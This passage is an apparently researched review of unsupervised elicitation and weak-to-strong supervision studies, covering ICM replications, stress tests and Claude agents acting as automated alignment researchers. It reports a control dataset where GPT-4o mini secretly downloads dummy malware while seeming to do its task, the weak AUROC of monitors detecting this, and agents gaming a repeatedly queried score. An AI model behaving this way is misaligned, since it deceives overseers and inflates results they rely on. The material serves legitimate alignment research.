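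This reading is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Training that collapses to near chance has become unstable, which is a different problem from running out of knowledge to elicit, and a better training procedure might recover part of the difference. Some of the extra 10 points may also come from learning the habits of the people and models that produced the labels. On Alpaca, for instance, 30,000 choices could teach a model what crowdworkers tend to like, which would raise its score without making it a better judge of helpfulness.

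The researchers did not run ICM itself on the larger sets and say only that it might also fall behind. Wen and colleagues' results with Claude 4 Sonnet reward models are consistent with this, since ICM kept up with 512 human labels but fell behind 5,000.

### Measuring elicitation

Related studies try to quantify how much a model has to learn before it can use a skill. Leike and Roger both co-authored the theoretical paper in this group. Roger was also the last author of the simple-methods study.

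*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper, tests how well a model performs when only a small random selection of its parameters is trained and the rest are frozen. Training 10 to 100 parameters could recover up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 10,000 is one in 800,000. So few parameters can hardly store a new skill, which means most of the ability must already have been in the frozen ones.

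Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, count bits instead. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), is the amount of information a model takes from its training labels that also helps it with new examples. Just before the model trains on each example, they record the probability p that it gives to the correct label. The cost of that label is log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin-flip guess costs 1 bit and a 90% prediction costs 0.15. They add up these costs over the first pass through the n training examples, then subtract what the same number of new labels would cost the finished model:

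EDL = Σ log₂(1/pᵢ) − n × (average cost of a new label after training)

Suppose a model gives the correct labels of four training examples probabilities of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9 as it learns, and then gives the correct labels of new examples a probability of 0.9. Its total loss is 1.82 bits on the training labels and would be 0.61 bits on four new ones, so the EDL is the difference, 1.2 bits. The model needed very little information to become accurate, as one would expect if it already had the skill. Suppose another model needs 1,000 examples to reach the same accuracy, with an average loss of 0.6 bits per label along the way. Its EDL is about 450 bits, which means it had to learn much more from the labels.

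Random labels take about 1 bit each to encode both before and after training, so the EDL is about zero. This fits the finding that random labels in a prompt help a good deal. The theory is about fine-tuning, not prompts, but in both cases the model can't learn anything from random labels, so any improvement has to come from the text of the examples and the model's existing knowledge.

Donoway and colleagues also expect each additional example to add less information than the one before in elicitation. In teaching, the information per example can rise at first, because the model may need to see examples of several parts of a skill before it can generalize. They caution that learning the required answer format can cause a similar change early in training, and recommend scoring only the answer itself. A true-or-false label can add at most 1 bit, so ICM's original datasets could have taught at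 most about 2,000 bits, and the larger ones about 30,000.

The best evidence that EDL measures what it is supposed to comes from an experiment that changed what the model knew. After researchers taught a model multiplication written with symbols, a related task that had needed teaching needed only elicitation, and the information required fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper that also uses EDL, reports that when a model already has a skill, a few bits from a single example can often elicit a large share of its best performance, and that teaching a skill takes orders of magnitude more.

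These measurements support the assumption that pretrained models have skills they don't show when asked directly. But computing the EDL requires correct labels for both training and testing, so the measurements don't help with the tasks where people most want unsupervised methods. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't calculate the EDL for their own runs, so their explanation of the 30,000-example result is based only on accuracy.

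### Running the official code

Besides building their own methods, Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reproduce ICM using the original researchers' released code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46%, below chance, before the algorithm finished a batch of 256 examples. On the gender task, it reached about 65%, then drifted down to about 60%.

Stopping at the peak would have given a respectable result, but finding the peak requires golden labels, so the team declined to report the early-stopped figures. The settings matched those behind the published results, and other researchers told the team that they had had similar problems. No known public reply explains the collapse. It is hard to say how much the collapse counts against the original results, because a coauthor of the ICM paper had replicated them on a Claude model with separate code. The released program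 may differ in some undiscovered way from what Wen and colleagues ran, or the search may be more sensitive to chance than the spread over three runs suggests.

This is hard to investigate because ICM takes so much compute. Scoring a labelling takes a separate run for every label in it, so the total number of runs grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples takes at least 33,000 runs, and labelling 1,000 takes at least 500,000. These figures assume one visit per example, and ICM usually needs two to four. With the 70B model on four Nvidia H200 chips, Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours to label 256 examples with ICM. The compute that bootstrapping needs grows only in proportion to the number of examples. The method labelled 1,000 examples from the same dataset in about 40 minutes with up to 128 examples in the prompt, and in a few minutes with up to 32.

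The stray space at the end of the original prompts matters because Llama models usually treat a space as the beginning of the next word, so a space on its own mostly comes before a number in ordinary text. Given "The capital of France is", the model continues with "Paris", but with a space at the end it continues with "1300KM from Spain". Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy a little and random few-shot accuracy more. The published baselines are therefore probably too low, which exaggerates ICM's advantage. The space may have lowered ICM's accuracy too, but the team couldn't check this without a working replication.

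The gender task changed the most. Golden labels in the prompt gave about 78%, down from 80% in the ICM paper, while the base model scored about 75% when asked directly, up from 65%. This cut the room for improvement from about 15 points to about 3, and bootstrapping with either confidence or consistency closed that gap. The researchers suspect the prompt format but don't know the full reason for the discrepancy. The model still beats the human annotators by a wide margin, but this skill, the only superhuman one in the ICM paper, now seems to need hardly any elicitation.

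### How the TruthfulQA rule leaks answers

The consistency rule for TruthfulQA, which groups answers by their golden labels, can raise accuracy. Suppose a question has three true answers and three false ones, and the model is sure of one but has to guess the other five. If it judged each answer separately, it would get 3.5 right on average. Under the rule, the label it is sure of determines the other five, so it gets all six right.

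The rule can also help through mutual predictability. In the question about European cities, for instance, ICM has to label all four answers True or all four False. Four contradictory claims labelled True make a confusing prompt, so the model may give those labels a lower probability. ICM would then favour the all-False labelling for a reason unrelated to geography.

Shrivastava and colleagues used the same rule to keep their results comparable, so their TruthfulQA scores with consistency have the same flaw. The size of the effect is uncertain, but ICM did only moderately worse on this benchmark without consistency, which suggests that leakage explains at most a moderate part of the score. GSM8K and Alpaca don't have this problem because their rules depend only on the answers.

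### ICM on moral judgements

Two other teams have used ICM and report no collapse. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei tested it on moral questions with four open-weight models from three families. One dataset was the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. They used only 2,024 of them because ICM takes a lot of compute. For every model, ICM's labels agreed with the crowd's at least 81% of the time, which was better than asking chat models and about as good as fine-tuning on human labels.

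Results were more uneven on ETHICS, a benchmark that divides moral questions by type. Accuracy on everyday moral judgements rose from 65% to 86% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67% to 96% for Mistral 7B. On utilitarian questions, where the model must pick the more pleasant of two situations, both models reached only 60%, up from 52% for Llama and 49% for Mistral. ICM thus did well only where the models probably already had a clear concept, which fits the view that it can only elicit concepts a model already has.

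Their other test looked for social bias with 8,094 statements that a particular group of people has, or should have, a particular human right. ICM's error rate was 4.1%, compared with 12.0% for the base models and 9.9% for the chat models. This result is weaker than it looks, because the test measures how consistently a model affirms these rights, so the right label appears to be True nearly every time. ICM's best-known failure is to give every example the same label, and if it labeled every statement True, it would get an almost perfect score.

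### ICM on national and personal values

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used ICM to predict what particular groups of people value. The groups were the populations of 13 countries, supporters of US political parties and independents, and people who prefer certain styles of reply. Shi Feng also co-wrote the ICM paper, so this study is less independent than the one on moral judgement.

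Each claim names the group, for example "The majority of people from Brazil would answer this question as: 'Should'". In the poem experiment, by contrast, nothing in the prompt told the model whose taste to follow. A base model labelled the claims, and a chat model from the same family then answered new questions with the labelled examples in its prompt. With Llama 3.1 70B, the chat model was about as accurate with ICM's labels as with golden labels on all four datasets. On survey questions about US politics, accuracy was 81.9% with ICM's labels and 81.0% with golden labels.

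The study also repeats the control from the ICM paper, in which the researchers change labels at random until the labels are exactly as accurate as ICM's but fit together less well. The researchers split the data into four parts, and this table gives the percentage accuracy on the international survey questions for each part.

| Labels in the prompt | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Average |
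|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (chat model asked directly) | 60.3 | 64.8 | 64.0 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| Equally accurate, errors at random | 64.6 | 64.5 | 65.8 | 72.9 | 67.0 |
| ICM | 68.8 | 73.0 | 65.8 | 79.1 | 71.7 |
| Golden | 68.5 | 70.4 | 68.0 | 76.8 | 70.9 |

Mahbub and colleagues say that ICM beat the control by about eight points here, and that the control did no better than no examples. Their own figures put ICM 4.7 points ahead of the control, and the control 3.1 points above no examples. The direction of the effect is still well supported, since ICM beat the control in 23 of 24 combinations of model and dataset.

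The ICM paper's result therefore holds up on new data, but this doesn't show that the ICM search is the best way to get labels that fit a model's own understanding. Bootstrapped labels should fit it too, since they also come from the model, and neither outside team compared ICM with consistent bootstrapping.

ICM's results depended heavily on the model and the group. With the smallest model, OLMo-3-7B, its labels gave worse results than using no examples on three of the four datasets. For Nigeria, ICM gave the 70B model no significant gain. The researchers then asked for human answers to the few questions on which ICM was least confident, fixed those labels and ran the search again. Four human labels raised accuracy for Nigeria by more than 30 points, to 70%, compared with 42% when they picked the questions at random. The researchers take this to mean that a little human feedback can correct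 how a model represents a group it otherwise represents poorly. The large change could also mean that the search was close to switching between two very different labellings, and luck may account for some of the gain because the team used one fixed random seed for these runs.

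## Stress tests where the truth is not the most obvious pattern

ICM and bootstrapping work best when the concept people want is also the one most salient to the model. Shrivastava and colleagues warned that simple methods like theirs may fail in real applications where some salient and consistent human beliefs are wrong. Researchers at Google had already raised a similar objection to contrast-consistent search (CCS) in 2023.

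### The 2023 objection

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of a question can satisfy the consistency rules that Burns and colleagues used in CCS to pick out truth. For example, a probe could track whether the question has an even number of letters, giving p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 for even questions and the reverse for odd ones. The two probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller is 0, so both terms of the CCS loss are zero. This is the lowest possible loss, even though the probe's output doesn't depend on the correct answer.

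The proof shows that such probes would score well, but not that training would find them or that a weighted sum of activations could compute the feature. Farquhar and colleagues argue that the result depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure, and that in practice the probe will learn whichever feature is most prominent in the activations.

Their main experiment used film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. With ordinary prompts, both CCS and principal component analysis (PCA) could tell positive reviews from negative ones. PCA is a standard technique that finds the direction in which the activations vary most, and it uses no logical rules. The researchers then described a character called Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" to each review at random. The probes now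 predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. In a simpler version, each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", and accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance.

Another test came closer to the real worry because Alice never gave her opinion on the text being classified. The prompt showed her sorting texts by topic and always mislabeling those about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed from the rest only in their random starting weights, gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies. PCA mostly gave the right answer, so this result is weaker than the one with film reviews.

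The researchers note that their probes may not be tracking Alice's beliefs. With the film reviews, a probe could just be detecting whether the word at the end of the text matches the word Alice used. That would still be a failure, but less like the case they worry about, in which a probe tracks what a simulated person believes.

Farquhar and colleagues predict that methods with more elaborate consistency rules will have the same problem, because anyone's coherent beliefs obey the same rules as the truth. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and an unsupervised method could find any of these instead of the model's own knowledge. Burns suggested in 2022 that there would be only a few such features, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one, but Farquhar and colleagues expect many.

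### The reply from ICM's developers

Wen and colleagues answer this criticism with mutual predictability, and they are partly right. Labels that depend on the number of letters in a question are logically consistent, but a model that had read a hundred of them probably still could not guess the next one, so ICM would give the labels a low score.

After reading a hundred reviews labelled with Alice's verdict, a model could predict the next label almost perfectly, perhaps more easily than it could judge the review itself. Labels that copied Alice might therefore get a higher ICM score than the correct ones. The consistency rules wouldn't prevent this, because Alice never calls the same review both positive and negative.

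Farquhar and colleagues' objection concerns prompts that describe the task clearly but also contain something more prominent. Wen and colleagues did not test ICM on such prompts. The prompt in their poem experiment never mentioned the preference they wanted.

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested the case where the truth is not the most obvious pattern, along with two other conditions they expect in real use. In one, the training set contains mostly one kind of example, and in the other, the questions have no definite answer. They compared asking the model directly, prompts with random labels, bootstrapping, CCS, PCA and easy-to-hard training. They also used golden labels to train probes and build prompts, to estimate the best achievable score.

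### Easy-to-hard training

The 2023 weak-to-strong experiments gave mixed results for easy-to-hard training, which uses human labels only for questions that people can answer reliably. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) reported much more positive results. Its first author, Peter Hase, later co-wrote the ICM paper.

They measured what they called the supervision gap recovered (SGR), with every model tested on hard questions:

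SGR = (trained on easy data − no training) / (trained on hard data − no training)

This is the PGR measured from the strong model's unaided accuracy, as in the work of Shrivastava and colleagues. On four benchmarks of science, maths and general knowledge, Llama 2 70B usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap, often from only eight or ten easy examples in the prompt. It recovered less when the examples were easier. On university-level science and maths questions, it recovered 74% with examples from US 8th grade (age about 13) and 57% with examples from 3rd grade (age about 8).

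Training on easy questions can work better than training on hard ones if people make more mistakes when labelling hard questions. When the researchers assumed that hard labels were wrong twice as often as easy ones, training on easy questions gave better results on hard questions once about 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard labels were wrong. They caution that the findings may not extend to questions that nobody can answer reliably, such as unsolved scientific problems, and that the models may have memorised some of the test questions.

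Canavan and colleagues tested a much harder kind of generalization. They trained their easy-to-hard probe only on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to judge maths solutions, political claims and computer commands. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that probes can generalize this far. Its probes, trained on simple facts, worked well on other simple facts but poorly on harder factual tasks, whichever prompt the researchers used.

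### Something more salient than truth

For the first condition, Canavan and colleagues took school maths problems from GSM8K, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and asked Llama 3.1 8B which was more correct. They then added a distraction that favoured one solution at random. In one version, the prompt included "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the final number from that solution. Another version added exclamation marks and other punctuation to the solution, and another changed its tense.

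Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the professor endorsed an answer. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the text had extra punctuation, and within 2 points when its tense was changed. The researchers suspect that the professor's opinion stands out to the model far more than tense does.

Part of the drop may be reasonable. A professor is usually right about school maths, and the prompt doesn't reveal that this one is right only half the time. Someone unsure of the sum would also give the professor's answer some weight. But the purpose of unsupervised elicitation is to find out what the model itself has worked out, and these methods mix that with someone else's opinion.

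Training probes on the right examples may help. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar problem in Llama 3.3 70B, where probes trained on one kind of truth often transferred to others but failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell people what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the kinds at once did well on every one. The model therefore seems to have a general representation of truth that probes trained on a narrow set of easy examples can miss. But when Canavan and colleagues added more kinds of easy statement to their own training set, the results in preliminary tests on GSM8K were about the same.

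Two other datasets needed no artificial distraction. One is LIAR, a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement is labeled for accuracy and for political leaning, and the two labels are unrelated in this test. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, this was still true of every method except combinations of many PCA probes.

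This is more worrying than the result with the professor, because the researchers stated clearly in the prompt what they wanted and the model still sorted the statements by politics. But it doesn't prove that the methods failed to elicit facts the model had learned, since an 8-billion-parameter model may have learned little about whether a particular politician's claim was accurate.

The other dataset, Civil Comments, contains reader comments from news sites. When the prompt asked which comments were sexually explicit, most methods produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. Bootstrapping was the exception, although it had failed on LIAR.

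### Training sets with few or no bad examples

A training set of mostly harmless examples is a particular problem for CCS, which subtracts the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activations, and does the same for the "No" texts. If every claim in the training set is true, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false, so subtracting the averages removes the difference between true and false as well as the difference between the two words.

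On GSM8K, the researchers varied the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%. CCS and PCA did much worse when all the solutions were correct, as the argument predicts. When all the solutions were incorrect, both methods did at least as well as on a balanced set, although the argument predicts they would do worse. The researchers call this surprising, and it suggests that the theory is incomplete.

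They also built a more realistic test from Ctrl-Z, a 2025 study of how to control untrusted AI agents. Each example is a sequence of ten commands that GPT-4o mini wrote to complete a task on a computer. In the safe sequences, the model was trying to do the task, and in the malicious ones it was trying to download and run dummy malware while appearing to do the task. The 3,438 sequences covered 157 tasks, and no task appeared in both the training and the test set. Safe sequences made up 50%, 99% or 100% of each training set.

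The researchers scored each method by AUROC, here the chance that it rates a random safe sequence as safer than a random malicious one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With training sets that were 99% or 100% safe, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't train on the commands and so can't be affected by an uneven mix of them, scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B. But with the 8B model it scored only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 on a balanced set.

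It is impressive that a probe trained on comparisons of numbers could detect malware at all, but an AUROC of 0.87 is not enough for reliable monitoring. Suppose that the scores of safe and malicious sequences form two bell curves of equal width, and that 10 sequences in 1,000 are malicious. A monitor with that AUROC that caught 8 of the 10 would also flag about 220 safe sequences. With an AUROC of 0.75, it would flag about 450.

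Results were already poor on the balanced set, which Canavan and colleagues attribute to salient features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths overall, so sorting them by length would do little better than chance.

The dataset also has a flaw that could make the task easier. A weaker model wrote at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences and none of the malicious ones, so a method could get some answers right by recognising that model's style.

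### Sums and political opinions

In the last condition, the researchers mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, which have no right answer. One example is the view that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. They used GPT-4o mini to rewrite the opinions so that none contained a claim that could be marked correct or incorrect. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect solutions very low scores, and opinions scores in between.

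To measure this, they defined relative confidence, where G is the set of scores on GSM8K, P is the set of scores on political opinions, and μ is the average of a set:

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²]

Var is the variance, which measures how spread out the scores are. The table shows three invented cases. In each, the maths scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

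| Scores on political opinions | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| All 0, so the method is undecided on every opinion | 100% |
| Average 0 and variance 1, the same as for maths | 50% |
| All 2, so the method separates politics from maths | 33% |

Some methods reached an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths solutions, but every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. If the average scores for opinions and sums are equal, a value below 60% means that the spread of scores for opinions is more than four-fifths of the spread for sums.

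CCS failed by learning to tell maths from politics, the most obvious difference between the texts. This failure is less relevant to real use, because few real datasets would combine such different subjects, and the researchers acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic. Bootstrapping was good at maths but classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. This is close to what Farquhar and colleagues predicted in 2023, since the labels were coherent and followed the beliefs of one political group.

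### Two attempted remedies

Canavan and colleagues hoped that combining many probes would help. Truth may be among the most salient features even when it is not the most salient, so one of the probes might find it. They used 128 or 256 probes, either random ones or the leading directions from PCA, and added them one at a time. Each probe got a weight of +1 if it agreed with the current group on more than half of the training examples, and −1 otherwise. But if many probes respond to the same distraction, the combined prediction will favour it.

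The other idea was to use easy labelled examples to steer the unsupervised methods towards truth. One version trained a single probe with the CCS loss on the hard examples and correct labels on the easy ones. Another weighted each probe in a group by its AUROC on the easy examples, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 got about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5. This resembles Burns's proposal to list the candidate features and pick out the right one, with easy questions used to pick it.

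These remedies sometimes helped, but none worked across all the tests. Groups of PCA probes followed factual accuracy instead of political leaning on LIAR, where all other methods failed, but they did not avoid the distraction on Civil Comments. On the mixture of maths and politics, the PCA group weighted by easy examples did worse on the maths than some other methods. Cluster-norm, a 2024 method designed to stop probes from picking up such distractions, made no appreciable difference to CCS or PCA when a professor endorsed an answer.

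### How far the results apply to ICM

The researchers replaced ICM with the bootstrapping method, which takes less compute, so the full ICM search might do better on these datasets. There isn't much reason to expect it to, because both methods favour labels that the model can predict from other labels, and the professor's choices are easy to predict. ICM's consistency rules wouldn't reject those choices either, since the professor never endorses both solutions to a problem.

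They also did not test any weak-to-strong method or fine-tuning, which Wen and colleagues used for their main results. Fine-tuning a model on labels that follow the professor would probably teach it to follow the professor. Weak-to-strong supervision could turn out differently. A weak supervisor who judges facts correctly 60% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to politics, gives the student some evidence that the task is about facts, while an unsupervised method has only the wording of the prompt to indicate this.

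The probes were set up using golden labels, which would not be available in real use. The researchers needed these labels to choose the layer where CCS did best on the original GSM8K, and to decide which end of each unsupervised probe's scale meant "true" by checking which gave the higher AUROC. They did not study models that deliberately interfere with elicitation.

### Failures that nobody would notice

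Canavan and colleagues could measure these failures only because they had golden labels for the test examples. Without such labels, a researcher would have to rely on signs like whether the model's labels contradict each other, whether the model is confident in them, and whether it can predict each one from the rest. Labels that follow a professor or a political party can do well on all of these, so a method could seem to work until it failed catastrophically. The researchers give the example of using unsupervised elicitation to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice, where nobody could assemble a test set in advance.

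They recommend developing new methods on datasets with the difficulties they studied, and warn that real tasks may have other, unforeseen ones. Checking a sample of labels by hand would catch some failures, since anyone who worked through a few of the maths problems would find that the professor was often wrong. It would not catch labels that reflected a common misconception, because the checkers would share it.

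## AI agents set to work on weak-to-strong supervision

In April 2026 Wen and colleagues gave the 2023 problem to AI agents to research. The agents proposed methods, wrote the code, ran the experiments and decided what to try next. Wen and colleagues call these agents automated alignment researchers (AARs). The results are evidence about both how well weak-to-strong supervision can work and how much of the research on it AI systems can do.

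### Teacher, student and researchers

The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. Wen and colleagues chose this pair because the student is much more capable, the teacher still does better than guessing, and each fine-tuning run takes less than two hours. The student is eight times the size of the teacher, a far smaller gap than the widest in the 2023 experiments, although it also belongs to a newer generation of models.

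The study has three testbeds, in which a model judges which of two chat replies is better, whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, or whether a piece of code is correct. Each testbed has one test set that resembles the training data and a second that differs from it. For maths, the second set comes from AIME, an American school competition, and for code it contains harder problems than those in training. The researchers also removed patterns that could give answers away. For example, correct and incorrect solutions in the coding data are equally common at every level of difficulty.

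The researchers were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment with code for the baseline methods and tools for training models. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and could download one another's code. Wen and colleagues kept the golden labels out of the sandboxes. To score its predictions, an agent sent them to a remote service, which returned the performance gap recovered (PGR).

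### Why they chose a problem with a score

Most alignment research has no metric for progress. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, contrasts "crisp" tasks, which have a verifiable outcome, with "fuzzier" ones that are much harder to verify. Weak-to-strong supervision is crisp because an agent can try an idea, check the PGR and try another without waiting for a person to judge the result. Wen and colleagues want to give such problems to agents so that people have more time for vaguer and riskier ones.

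The researchers also chose this problem because they could train better agents for fuzzy tasks if agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many subjects. Anthropic gives the example of scoping a research project. People can judge a project plan only imperfectly, so their ratings would be the weak labels, and the method would have to elicit better judgement than the ratings reflect.

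As in 2023, the PGR can be calculated only because the researchers chose tasks with known answers. Agents can therefore search for methods only on a stand-in for the real problem, and how well a method transfers matters at least as much as its score.

### Four baselines and nine agents

Two of the authors first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers on the chat data:

- training the student on the weak labels,
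- training it only on the weak labels that the teacher is confident about,
- unsupervised elicitation based on the student's own unaided answers,
- critic training, in which the student learns to write critiques that help the weak teacher.

The best of these reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing and model use. A student trained without golden labels was thus almost as accurate as one trained with them.

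People still gave the agents some direction by assigning each one a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. In *Import AI 454*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes another from the study, which was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation. Agents without these starting points soon settled on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They still scored a little below 0.7, almost three times the human score.

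Wen and colleagues tracked this crowding by having Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families and measuring the spread of ideas by entropy. The entropy is zero if all nine agents are working in the same family and log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, if each is working in a different one.

More detailed guidance lowered the agents' performance. In preliminary runs, a fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding and testing pushed them into full experiments before they had checked the assumption behind an idea. A long list of specific ideas that Claude wrote in advance also did badly, because many of them sounded sensible but didn't work.

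### How the discovered methods use the weak labels

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods. None of the five is credited with the record score of 0.97.

| Method | PGR | What it takes from the weak teacher | What it takes from the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS with a random search | 0.93 | Labels, and which end of the probe means "better" | Consistency and confidence of its answers |
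| Noisy-label model ("EM posterior") | 0.78 | Labels, treated as unreliable evidence | Its unaided judgement under several prompts |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | Labels | Whether examples it represents in similar ways share a label |
| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | Labels, and the teacher's confidence in them | Nothing |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Labels | How much its error on each example falls during training |

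The 0.93 method starts from contrast-consistent search (CCS), the 2022 probing method. Chat preferences suit CCS because a pair of replies can appear in either order, and "A is better than B" is the opposite of "B is better than A". The method has four steps:

1. Fit a CCS probe at each layer of the student and keep the one with the lowest loss. The probe doesn't reveal which end of its scale means "better", so choose the reading that agrees with most of the weak labels.
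2. Compare the probe's verdict with the weak label on every training example. Give the example a high weight if they agree and at least one is confident, and a very low weight if they disagree. Draw a new training set using these weights and train the student on it for one pass.
3. Make small random changes to the student's trainable parameters, and move them in whichever direction makes its answers to 200 unlabelled examples more consistent and more confident.
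4. Do all this with 16 random seeds, drop the most extreme predictions and average the rest.

The quantity that the search in step 3 tries to raise is the average over the examples of

(1 − |p − (1 − p′)|) × |2p − 1|

Here p is the probability the student gives to A being better when A comes first, and p′ is the probability it gives to B being better when B comes first. A student that answers 0.9 and 0.1 scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. One that answers 0.9 both times, favouring whichever reply comes first, scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and one that answers 0.5 both times scores zero. The two factors measure consistency and confidence, as the two terms of the original CCS loss do, but they use the student's answers instead of its activations.

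The weak labels contribute little after the first training pass, but they determine which end of the probe means "better". Burns and colleagues had needed golden labels for this. A teacher that is right somewhat more than half the time is good enough, provided that the probe has found the right concept.

Farquhar and colleagues' objection to CCS still applies in part, because a student that always preferred the longer reply would also be consistent and confident. The weak labels protect against this only if the teacher doesn't favour longer replies too. If the teacher does, agreement between probe and teacher would reinforce the preference for length.

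The noisy-label method, which scored 0.78, assumes that the teacher is more reliable on some examples than on others. It first asks the untrained student which reply is better, using several prompts and showing the replies in both orders, and takes the answers as a starting probability. It then estimates how likely the teacher is to be right on each example from features such as the teacher's confidence and whether the student agrees. It combines the two using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

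Suppose that the student gives A a 70% chance of being better and the teacher chooses A. If the teacher is thought to choose A 80% of the time when A is better and 30% of the time when it is worse, the combined probability is

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 86%

If the same teacher chooses B, the probability falls to 40%. If a teacher picks A 55% of the time when A is better and 50% when it is worse, its choice of A raises the estimate only from 70% to 72%. The student then trains on the combined labels, and its new predictions help re-estimate the teacher's reliability. This cycle runs twice. The confidence loss from 2023 also blended the teacher's label with the student's prediction, but it gave the teacher the same weight on every example.

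The MDL curriculum trains the student for two passes on the half of the examples the teacher is most confident about, then for three gentler passes on all of them. This is close to one of the paper's baselines, training on confident weak labels, yet it scored 0.68, while no baseline on the chat data scored above 0.23. The second phase may matter a great deal. Further tuning might also have improved the baselines considerably, or some of the 0.68 may come from picking good runs.

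### Weighing the 0.97

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively made their test set a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods, not to measure how well the chosen one performs. They considered limiting submissions, but found that only a very strict limit, about ten in hundreds of hours, affected the agents' attempts to game the score.

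The highest of many noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best score would be about 0.08 too high on average. A narrow gap between teacher and ceiling would magnify this error. Such luck could explain the difference between 0.97 and, say, 0.9, but hardly the difference between 0.97 and 0.23.

The comparison with people is also uneven. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' 800. They were tuning published methods, while the agents started with their baseline code and were free to invent new methods. The result is good evidence that $18,000 of agent time can improve greatly on a week's tuning by two people. How a human team would do with the same hours, freedom and access to scores is unknown.

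The scores have a subtler problem. The winning methods don't use golden labels to train a student, but the agents chose and refined them over hundreds of hours using feedback that depended on golden labels. The agents used the PGR to make many choices, including how to weight the examples and how many seeds to average. A team supervising a superhuman model would not have this feedback. Burns and colleagues refused to count early stopping as a method in 2023 for the same reason.

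### Maths, code and a production model

Wen and colleagues tested whether the methods worked beyond the chat data by applying two of them to the maths and coding testbeds, adjusting settings but not adding or removing parts. According to Anthropic, the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter still twice the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. Wen and colleagues attribute this to its heavy reliance on the student's unaided answers, which are much weaker for code than for maths.

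The 0.94 on maths is the best evidence that the 0.97 wasn't mostly luck, because the agents hadn't developed the method on that data. The coding result shows how quickly the benefit shrinks when the student has less relevant knowledge. Both tests used small models. Golden labels may have helped here too, because adjusting settings usually involves comparing scores.

The researchers tested the noisy-label method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training infrastructure and a dataset of preferences about the helpfulness of chat replies. Their best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They attribute this to the student's unaided judgements of the production data, which were too weak to correct the labels. They had only tried asking the student for a one-word choice between A and B, the simplest method, and suspect that letting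 it reason first might work better.

This is a little surprising, because internal coherence maximization (ICM) also started from a Claude 4 Sonnet base model's unaided judgements of preference data, and it produced a reward model good enough to train a competitive assistant. ICM's version for long texts then relabels the data over several rounds of fine-tuning, which may make up for weak initial judgements. The two experiments used different data and points of comparison, so they don't directly contradict each other.

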